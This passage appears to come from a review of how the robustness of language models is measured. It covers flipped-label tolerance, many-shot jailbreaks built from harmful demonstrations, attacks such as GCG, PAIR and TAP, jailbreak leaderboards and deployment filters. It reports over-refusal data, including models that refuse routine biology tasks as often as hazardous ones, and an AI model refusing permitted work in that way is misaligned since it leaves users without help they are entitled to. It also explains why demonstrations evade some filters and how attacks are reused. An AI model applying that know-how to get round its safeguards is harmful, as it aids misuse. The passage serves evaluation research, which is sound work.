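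Larger models are often less sensitive to the order of demonstrations. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the standard deviation of accuracy across ten random orders. The standard deviation fell from 2.2 percentage points for the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to 1.2 points for the 7-billion version. It was 2.3 points for GPT-5 Nano, a newer commercial model. Order effects also add random error to the other tests, because a researcher who flips labels still has to put the demonstrations in some order.

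### Head dimension and tolerance of flipped labels

Zhang's *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) argues that robustness grows with a model's capacity, which it measures by the dimension of the attention heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that decides which earlier tokens to draw on, and its dimension is the number of values it uses to represent each token. For the simplified linear transformer, the paper derives the bound

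worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ × ρ × √(d/m) + C₂ × ρ² / √N + O(1/N)

Here ρ is how far an attacker can shift the task distribution, m is the head dimension, d is the input dimension, N is the number of demonstrations, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. If the C₁ term dominates, the tolerable shift grows with the square root of m, so a model needs heads four times as large to tolerate twice the shift. The C₂ term does not contain m, so the shift this bound guarantees levels off once m is large.

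In this theory, the attacker makes the hidden rule unusual, but the examples in the prompt still follow it, apart from ordinary noise. Flipping labels instead makes the examples contradict the rule. Zhang acknowledges that the two attacks don't correspond exactly and presents the experiment on real language models as a qualitative stress test.

That experiment covered 21 models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. Each model labelled texts as SAFE or UNSAFE after seeing four or eight demonstrations, some of them with flipped labels. Despite the labels, this is ordinary classification, and no one asks the model for harmful output. The score is the largest flipped fraction that leaves accuracy above 70%, averaged over three runs. For the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models the results were:

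| Parameters | Head dimension | Layers | Accuracy with 8 clean demonstrations | Tolerated fraction, 4 demonstrations | Tolerated fraction, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 64 | 24 | 84% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 28 | 97% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 billion | 128 | 36 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 28 | 98% | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The paper's main text emphasises the rise from 0.44 to 0.51 to 0.59 with eight demonstrations. It also notes that the 7-billion model scored slightly lower than the 3-billion one with four demonstrations, and attributes this to the larger model having fewer layers. The 7-billion model's score with eight demonstrations, 0.47, appears only in the appendix and is lower than those of the 1.5-billion and 3-billion models.

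The number of layers doesn't explain the rest of the table well. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models have the same head dimension and number of layers, so they have equal capacity by Zhang's measure for real models. Yet their scores with four demonstrations differ by 0.17, much more than the 0.03 between the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion models, where the head dimension doubles. The paper also reports an R² of 0.999 for a power law in total parameters fitted to the three smaller models with four demonstrations, but a fit to the published values gives about 0.77.

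Other model families show a similar drop at their largest sizes. With four demonstrations, the score fell from 0.30 to 0.20 between the two largest capable Cerebras-GPT models, and from 0.31 to 0.22 between the two capable Pythia models. The scores have no error bars, so these differences may be partly due to chance. On the SAFE/UNSAFE task, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about 0.32 percentage points of accuracy for each additional percentage point of labels flipped. If the order of the demonstrations changes its accuracy by 2.2 points, as on the tasks that Li and colleagues used, its tolerated fraction would shift by about 0.07 in a single run, which is as large as the gap between the two smallest models with eight demonstrations.

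### How the 70% threshold affects the score

Across the 21 models, the tolerated fraction correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on clean demonstrations. Zhang takes this to mean that a model must be able to learn from examples before it can be robust. That is plausible, but the scoring rule would produce some of the correlation anyway. A model whose clean accuracy is below 70% can hardly score above zero, however little the flipped labels affect it. Above that threshold, a model with higher clean accuracy can lose more before it falls to 70%. Suppose two models both lose half a percentage point of accuracy for each percentage point of labels flipped. A model that starts at 84% reaches 70% when 28% of the labels are wrong, while one that starts at 100% reaches it when 60% are wrong.

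According to the paper's appendix, some of the gain from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters reflects better clean accuracy. A plot of accuracy against the fraction of flipped examples would show clean accuracy separately from the rate of decline.

### Scores above one half

A score above 0.5 is puzzling because it means the model was right more than 70% of the time even though most of the labels in its prompt were wrong. A model that learned from those labels would learn the reverse of the intended rule and do worse than chance. Even a perfect learner would therefore score no more than about 0.5. To do better, a model has to rely on what it already knows about the words SAFE and UNSAFE.

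Zhang makes this argument in the appendix about a different result, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a sentiment task. The model tolerated a fraction of 0.60 with four demonstrations, but Zhang calls this score a "prior-dominated artifact" because the model's accuracy fell 18 times more slowly on the sentiment task than on the SAFE/UNSAFE task. Zhang gives no such warning about the 3-billion-parameter model's 0.60 on the SAFE/UNSAFE task, the highest score in the table. The appendix also doesn't give that model's rate of decline, which would help to show whether it too relied on prior knowledge.

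The way the experiment flipped labels may also have contributed. The paper describes flipped fractions only from 0 to 0.5, which does not explain the scores at 0.60. With four demonstrations, 0.60 would be 2.4 labels. If the software rounded this down to two, half of the labels were wrong, so the demonstrations would have favoured neither rule and the model would still have needed prior knowledge to reach 70%.

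### Larger models and harmful demonstrations

In 2024, Anil and colleagues used harmful demonstrations to attack models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models tended to need fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, because their power-law curves fell faster.

This doesn't mean larger models are easier to jailbreak in general. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), average vulnerability to adversarial prompts fell from 0.784 for models with 150 million parameters to 0.491 for models with a billion. That result is not specific to harmful demonstrations, and the models are tiny by current standards.

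Tests with flipped labels have given conflicting results about the effect of model size. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that large models followed flipped labels more than small ones did. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and explains it with a theory about linear transformers much like the one Zhang studies. In this account, a small model attends only to the most important features of the input, while a large one also picks up minor features and, with them, more of the noise in the labels.

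The two theories may be compatible, because they describe different disturbances. Attending to minor features hurts when labels are noisy, but it can help when the task changes and those features begin to matter. Shi and colleagues' formula includes this trade-off.

The experiments may also be compatible because they measure different things. In the tests by Jerry Wei and colleagues, the accuracy of large models started higher and ended lower than that of small ones as the share of flipped labels rose from none to all. Zhang's threshold reflects only the early part of such a curve, before accuracy falls below 70%. If the accuracy of text-davinci-002 had fallen in a straight line from 90.3% to 22.5%, the model would have tolerated about 30% of labels being wrong. A small model that stayed at 60% throughout would score zero, even though the flipped labels had no effect on it.

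### Following and ignoring demonstrations

The results for flipped labels and harmful demonstrations can both be true if larger models are better at finding the pattern in a prompt. The table compares a model that follows the overall pattern with one that ignores the demonstrations.

| Model's behaviour | Corrupted demonstrations, with fewer than half the labels wrong | Harmful demonstrations, all showing compliance |
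|---|---|---|
| Follows the overall pattern | Gives the right label, because most demonstrations support it. Scores as robust. | Complies with the target request. Scores as vulnerable. |
| Ignores the demonstrations | Gives the right label if the label names make the task clear. Scores as robust. | Refuses, if it would refuse without demonstrations. Scores as resistant. |

A model that is better at finding patterns can recover the intended rule from a prompt with a few wrong labels, but it also picks up a consistent pattern of compliance in a jailbreak prompt more quickly. The findings on model size from Zhang and from Anil and colleagues could therefore both be right. Once most of the labels are wrong, such a model also fails on corrupted demonstrations, as Jerry Wei and colleagues saw in large models.

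A model that ignores the demonstrations scores well on both tests, but it has lost the ability that the tests are supposed to examine. The loss would matter to users because, as *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* points out, learning from examples lets them control a model's output more precisely. Anil and colleagues warn that if jailbreaks and ordinary in-context learning use the same circuits, it may be hard to stop the jailbreaks without damaging the learning.

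A real model doesn't always match a single row of the table. Google's PaLM models followed flipped labels to some extent, with accuracy falling as low as 31% when every label was flipped. Flan-PaLM, the version trained to follow instructions, never fell clearly below chance, but it was better than PaLM at learning tasks with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". This training made the model learn more from demonstrations when it had no prior knowledge of the labels, and less when they contradicted its prior knowledge. Instruction tuning did not have the same effect on the Qwen models. With four demonstrations, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's tolerated fraction fell from 0.53 to 0.40 after tuning, while the 3-billion-parameter model's stayed at 0.60.

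### Reporting clean accuracy beside both scores

Researchers should therefore report how well a model learns from clean demonstrations alongside either robustness score. Clean accuracy on a familiar task is not enough. In Krishna Kumar's test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.4% on film reviews without demonstrations and 92.5% with eight correct ones, so a model that ignored the demonstrations would have scored almost as well. Training can also raise accuracy without making a model more responsive to its prompt. When Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on three tasks, ordinary performance improved, but in all six cases the models also stuck more firmly to the original meanings of the labels. It's better to measure clean accuracy with meaningless labels, or at least to subtract the model's accuracy without demonstrations.

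Few studies seem to run both kinds of robustness test on the same models. Separate papers report results for Llama 3.1 8B, but together they don't give a clear picture. With eight flipped demonstrations, the model followed the wrong labels about half the time. With harmful demonstrations, its attack success rate was 63.5% in one test by Chen and colleagues and 0% in one by Kim and colleagues, which used far longer prompts. These two jailbreak results differ too much to use either as the model's score in a comparison with label flipping. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* comes closer to a direct comparison because it also tested learning from harmless examples, but it did not include flipped labels.

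A joint study could give each model the same number of demonstrations in every test and measure its accuracy on "foo" and "bar" with clean demonstrations, its accuracy on the same task as the share of flipped labels rises, and its attack success rate with and without harmful demonstrations. Suppose two models both have an attack success rate of 2% and keep 90% accuracy on film reviews when three of eight labels are wrong. If one scores 51% on clean "foo" and "bar" prompts and the other 94%, the first is mostly ignoring its examples, and only the second shows in-context learning that is robust in both senses.

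## Comparison with other measures of resistance to misuse

A model that resists harmful demonstrations may still be vulnerable to other jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues list 34 attacks in their survey, but not the attack by Wei and colleagues or many-shot jailbreaking. A model's score on in-context attacks is evidence of its general resistance only if models that resist demonstrations also tend to resist other attacks.

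### Demonstrations and other attacks on HarmBench

Wei and colleagues set their attack beside six others on HarmBench. GCG searches for a separate suffix for each request, GCG-M looks for one suffix that works on many requests, and GCG-T reuses suffixes found on other models. AutoDAN evolves a prompt by trial and selection. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in the light of the target's replies. The attack success rates were:

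| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Average of the first five | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 66% | 67% | 33% | 59% | 70% | 58.8% | – | – |
| GCG-M | 62% | 61% | 21% | 53% | 64% | 52.0% | – | – |
| AutoDAN | 66% | 66% | 1% | 47% | 72% | 49.2% | – | – |
| GCG-T | 61% | 55% | 20% | 38% | 65% | 47.6% | 63% | 22% |
| PAIR | 54% | 48% | 9% | 50% | 53% | 42.6% | 61% | 39% |
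| TAP | 51% | 55% | 9% | 53% | 63% | 46.1% | 70% | 43% |
| Demonstrations | 62% | 65% | 50% | 53% | 69% | 59.8% | 77% | 65% |

Demonstrations have the highest average, one point above GCG, but only because of the Llama 2 results. GCG did better on each of the other four models, averaging 65.5% against about 62% for demonstrations.

GCG and attacks that use demonstrations would not be equally dangerous even if their averages were identical. GCG requires access to the model's weights because it uses gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the output, so nobody outside OpenAI could run it on GPT-4. An attacker using demonstrations needs only an interface that accepts them.

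The attacks also take different amounts of computing. According to Wei and colleagues, GCG makes hundreds of passes through the model for each request, while demonstrations need only one, though over a much longer prompt. Producing their demonstrations also took computing, because they came from running GCG on Vicuna, but an attacker only has to do this once and can reuse the demonstrations on every later request.

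The attacks also differ in the number of attempts per request. In the version that Wei and colleagues ran for another experiment, PAIR can rewrite a request up to 20 times, whereas the success rates for demonstrations come from one prompt per request.

Wei and colleagues ran the tests with demonstrations themselves but copied the other figures from HarmBench's published results. When they ran some of the same attacks on AdvBench for a different part of the paper, the results were very different. AutoDAN succeeded against Llama 2 on 54% of requests, compared with 1% in the copied figures, and GCG-T succeeded against GPT-4 on 1%, compared with 22%. The requests, judges and attack settings all differed, so a success rate copied from elsewhere is a poor baseline even if the attack has the same name.

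The table gives mixed evidence on whether an in-context score predicts resistance to other attacks. Demonstrations and GCG rank the first five models in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Llama 2 was the most resistant of the five under every attack. But the rank correlation between demonstrations and PAIR is only 0.5. GPT-4 fits the pattern even less well, because it resisted GCG-T, PAIR and TAP better than Vicuna 7B did, but demonstrations succeeded against it slightly more often. This reversal arose because GPT-4 received more demonstrations, but even when both models received 15, GPT-4 led by only 7 points, compared with 39 under GCG-T.

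### The chance of a break in one attempt

In 2024 few developers reported comparable figures for any kind of attack. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University described safety tests as largely unstandardised. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, and evaluators had used only 12 of them on leading models. In response, they ran 24 models on the same five benchmarks, including HarmBench and XSTest. The public comparisons of 2026 cover newer models and stronger attacks, but they measure resistance in different units.

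The simplest measure is the chance that a single attempt at misuse succeeds. The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports this chance for 54 models on requests about chemical and biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 1.4% on chemical requests and 2.9% on biological ones. The corresponding figures are 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

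These are low rates, but an attacker can try more than once. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models. It reports that 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts on 26 models succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. Participants made more than 1,200 attempts each on average. An attempt is a single message, so a long conversation counts as several attempts.

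Success rates measured with different attempt limits can look contradictory. Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that, in July 2026, researchers at the technology company Cisco reached success rates of up to 88% within five turns of conversation. Five independent attempts with a 6% chance each would succeed about 27% of the time, so extra attempts alone can't explain the gap between 6% and 88%. The models and requests also differed, and each turn of a conversation can build on the last.

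Gray Swan describes the attacks behind its misuse scores as single-turn and multi-turn, and does not mention many-shot prompts. In a multi-turn attack, the model wrote the earlier replies itself, whereas the replies in harmful demonstrations are invented. A model could therefore have a low break rate on the tracker and still be vulnerable to hundreds of demonstrations.

### The cost of finding a reusable jailbreak

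FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures resistance by the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) randomly assembled 1,000 attacks from 67 techniques and ran them on four leading models. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it met that threshold again, on the full set of 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of a domain's full set counted as a universal jailbreak. The cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found.

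The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An experienced attacker then put together 500 more combinations by hand. Of these, 385 were universal for Grok, 231 for Gemini, and none for the other two models.

A search that finds no jailbreak gives only a lower limit on the cost of finding one. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Timm and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to estimate that a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200 to find. The limit is the same for both models, so it doesn't show which is more resistant.

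The dollar figures also depend on the definition of cost. Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first universal jailbreak, correcting for near-duplicate attacks. This cost was $102 to $206 per domain for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology, where the search found nothing for either model. The order of the models stayed the same. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), explains that the figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools and are not market prices. Its claim that $58 bought an attack that worked across every domain tested is less careful, because the $58 figure counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain.

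A universal jailbreak is an attack that works on every request, and the overall success rate does not show how many such attacks exist. Suppose a researcher tries 100 attacks on each of 100 requests, and 10% of the attempts succeed. This could happen because every attack works on ten requests, in which case none is universal, or because ten attacks work on every request and the other 90 on none. An attacker gains a prompt that can be reused on any request only in the second case.

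The same set of harmful demonstrations can be reused before any request. The demonstrations that Wei and colleagues used on GPT-4 would have passed FAR.AI's 75% threshold on AdvBench (81%) but not on HarmBench (65%).

Judge error also makes the 75% bar stricter than it looks. On 600 responses labelled by people, the automated judges missed 23.6% of the successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those rates, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests for the judges to record 75%. In biology the judges missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked would be recorded at about 67% on average and would usually not count. The miss rate must be lower for the fullest answers, because the expert's attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of any for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of safety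 than it seems.

One of the 67 techniques Timm and colleagues use, "few-shot priming", adds harmful demonstrations in the form of invented turns that show the assistant complying. But they usually combine it with other techniques, and they describe no many-shot version. They leave out attacks that search against the live target, such as GCG, because these cost too much to run at this scale. The leaderboard therefore has little overlap with the attacks in the HarmBench table.

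### Harmless requests and over-refusal

The leaderboard's requests are all harmful, so a model that refused everything would come first. Any test that counts only successful attacks has this weakness, including in-context jailbreak tests. Llama 2, the most resistant of the first five models in the HarmBench table, was also the one that refused most of JailbreakBench's harmless requests.

A refusal rate on harmful requests is more informative alongside a refusal rate on harmless requests about the same subjects. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* introduces a test with 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 tasks that resemble real research but conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many of the combinations refused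 routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. Their refusals of the hazardous tasks can't have been a response to the hazard, but a test with only those tasks would have counted them as resistance to misuse.

Developers can make a model safer without making it refuse more harmless questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares how often models refuse hazardous biology questions with how often they answer benign ones, and reports that some models are safer than others but refuse no more of the benign questions.

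Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a Safety Index. The score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index covers 56 models and draws on five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up under attack.

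When a score combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, the weights and the type of mean determine how much a model can gain by refusing everything. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is an arithmetic mean with two-thirds of the weight on refusals. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones scores 93. A model that refuses everything scores 67, slightly more than the 65 scored by a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones. With a harmonic mean, the model that refuses everything would come last, with a score of zero, because it answers no harmless requests.

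Artificial Analysis describes the adversarial part of the index as a test of "common adversarial techniques". These could include harmful demonstrations, but the description does not make this clear. Even if they do, one combined number would not show the demonstrations' effect.

### The model and the filters around it

Users of a commercial model rarely interact with the model alone. GovAI's report *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* distinguishes safeguards in the model, such as safety training, from safeguards in its deployment, such as monitoring and access controls. A filter may block a request before it reaches the model or stop an answer before it reaches the user. An attack success rate measured through a company's interface therefore reflects the combined effect of the model and any such safeguards.

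Timm and colleagues separated the two for requests without any jailbreak. This table shows the share of their technical requests that each company's interface blocked before the model generated anything:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% | 80.6% | 19.9% | 5.6% | 80.6% |
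| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8% | 97.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 80.6% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |

Filters blocked these requests before they reached Fable 5, so the results show nothing about its own training. Most of the chemical and explosives requests did reach Sol, which refused almost all of them. Filters may also explain why Gemini and Grok had no universal jailbreaks in biology, the one domain where their interfaces blocked most requests. But the table covers only plain requests, and an attack can disguise a request so that a filter misses it.

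Many in-context tests run open models without any filter, so their results measure the model's own resistance, which is what matters for a theory of in-context learning, but not the risk from a commercial product. Filters could also stop some attacks more easily than others. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter for improbable text easily detects GCG's gibberish but not demonstrations in ordinary language. A filter for dangerous content might detect the demonstrations more easily, because a prompt can contain hundreds of harmful answers, but the filter would have to read the whole conversation and not only the last message.

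Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' interfaces and open models on its own computers without filters. This is realistic, since an attacker who has a model's weights can leave the filters out. But it means a gap in the index between a closed model and an open one doesn't show which has the better safety training.

### How the unit can reverse a ranking

Two units of measurement can rank models differently, even for the same attack on the same requests. In a hypothetical example, an attacker sends the same 50,000-token prompt filled with harmful demonstrations to two models. Model A costs $5 per million tokens and model B costs $0.50. The example excludes the cost of the answers and treats attempts as independent.

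| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in one attempt | 10% | 2% |
| Average number of attempts per success | 10 | 50 |
| Price of one attempt | $0.25 | $0.025 |
| Average cost per success | $2.50 | $1.25 |

Model B is five times as resistant as model A when measured by the success rate of a single attempt, but A is twice as resistant as B when measured by cost per success. This is because each attempt on A costs ten times as much as one on B but is only five times as likely to succeed.

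Both rankings are valid, but for different attackers. If a company closes accounts after a few suspicious requests, the number of attempts matters more, and B is safer. If an attacker can automate the attack and nobody intervenes, the cost matters more, and A is safer. A drawback of using cost is that it can change when the safeguards don't. If A's developer cut its price to $2 per million tokens, the cost per success would fall to $1.00, and A would look worse than B on both measures.

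### Conditions for a fair comparison

To compare the resistance of two models, or the strength of two attacks, a researcher has to keep the following the same:

- the harmful requests, with none of them used to develop the attack
- the judge, which people should check on a sample of responses from each model
- the threat model, including whether the attacker can invent earlier turns or write the system message
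- the budget, in attempts and also in tokens or dollars
- the kind of system, with or without filters, and the period in which the tests take place
- a set of harmless requests on the same subjects

The budget is the hardest factor to equalise when one of the attacks uses demonstrations, because the same number of attempts then uses very different numbers of tokens. Researchers can report the success rate at several budgets to avoid choosing between matching attempts and matching tokens.

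The date of a test matters because companies change their systems after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeated a test of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers between October 6 and November 5, 2026. Most scores stayed flat, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. Two groups using identical methods could have reached different conclusions about this model's over-refusal if they tested it a few weeks apart.

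Large comparisons rarely meet every condition. Timm and colleagues used the same requests and judges for all four models, but tested Gemini about two weeks before the others. They also first screened Fable 5 and Sol at a medium level of reasoning, but ran Gemini and Grok at a high level. They argue that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. If so, the difference in reasoning level favoured Gemini and Grok and can't explain why they did worse.

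The three public measures differ from an in-context test, and from one another, on several of these points:

| | In-context jailbreak test | Gray Swan | Timm and colleagues | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Success rate with a given number of demonstrations | Chance of a break in one attempt | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Weighted mean of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |
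| Harmful demonstrations | The whole attack | Not mentioned | One of 67 techniques | Not specified |
| Effect of harmless requests on the score | Usually none | None | None | Lower score for refusing them |

### One score or several

A single score is useful to someone who has to choose one model, because that person has to weigh different risks against each other anyway. A published formula at least lets others criticize the weights. Very large differences are also likely to remain under any reasonable choice of weights. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, published a combined security score that ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues also found many ways to break Grok 4.3, and they found other Claude models highly resistant.

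A combined score can hide the weaknesses of a model in the middle of a ranking. Ubicloud, a cloud company, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an overall score of 78.90, the unweighted average of five scores that include 59.02 for resisting instructions hidden in other text and 95.35 for factual accuracy. The high accuracy score offsets much of the low score for resisting hidden instructions, even though accuracy has little to do with misuse. Xu and colleagues argue more generally for reporting a profile of separate scores. They rate attacks on seven measures, including how consistently an attack works and whether it transfers to other models, and report that the results often contradict conclusions drawn from success rates alone. Two attacks with similar success rates may also exploit different weaknesses, which call for different defences.

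The case for a single score is stronger if different attacks rank models in the same way. Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of random and expert attacks on Grok and Gemini in each of the five domains and found a high rank correlation of 0.93. Skilled attackers mostly did better where random ones already did well. However, the figure covers only two models and both sets of attacks came from the same 67 techniques, so it does not show that an unrelated attack would find the same weaknesses.

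Two tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro led to very different conclusions. Ubicloud gave the model 93.5 out of 100 for resisting PAIR and GCG attacks from JailbreakBench. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested it for FAR.AI on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, and judged its built-in safeguards brittle. The requests differed, but the age of the attacks may matter more, because a model can resist old attacks and still be easy to break with new versions of them. JailbreakBench dates from 2024, and Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public attacks to work less well because developers patch them, so they adapted each technique before using it.

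A defence can also work much better against one attack than another. On AdvBench, Wei and colleagues found that two refusal demonstrations cut GCG-T's success rate against Vicuna from 60% to 4%, but cut PAIR's only from 59% to 48%. Averaging the two defended rates would give 26%, which is far from the rate for either attack.

Publishing a profile and a summary together avoids some of these problems. Security engineers already do this for software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10 along with the ratings behind it. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar scheme for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scheme rates a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A many-shot prompt might rate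 high for how widely it works because it is reusable, but lower for ease of use if it needs an interface that accepts invented turns. These ratings apply to individual jailbreaks, so a profile of a model would still need a separate entry for harmful demonstrations, with the success rate at several prompt lengths.
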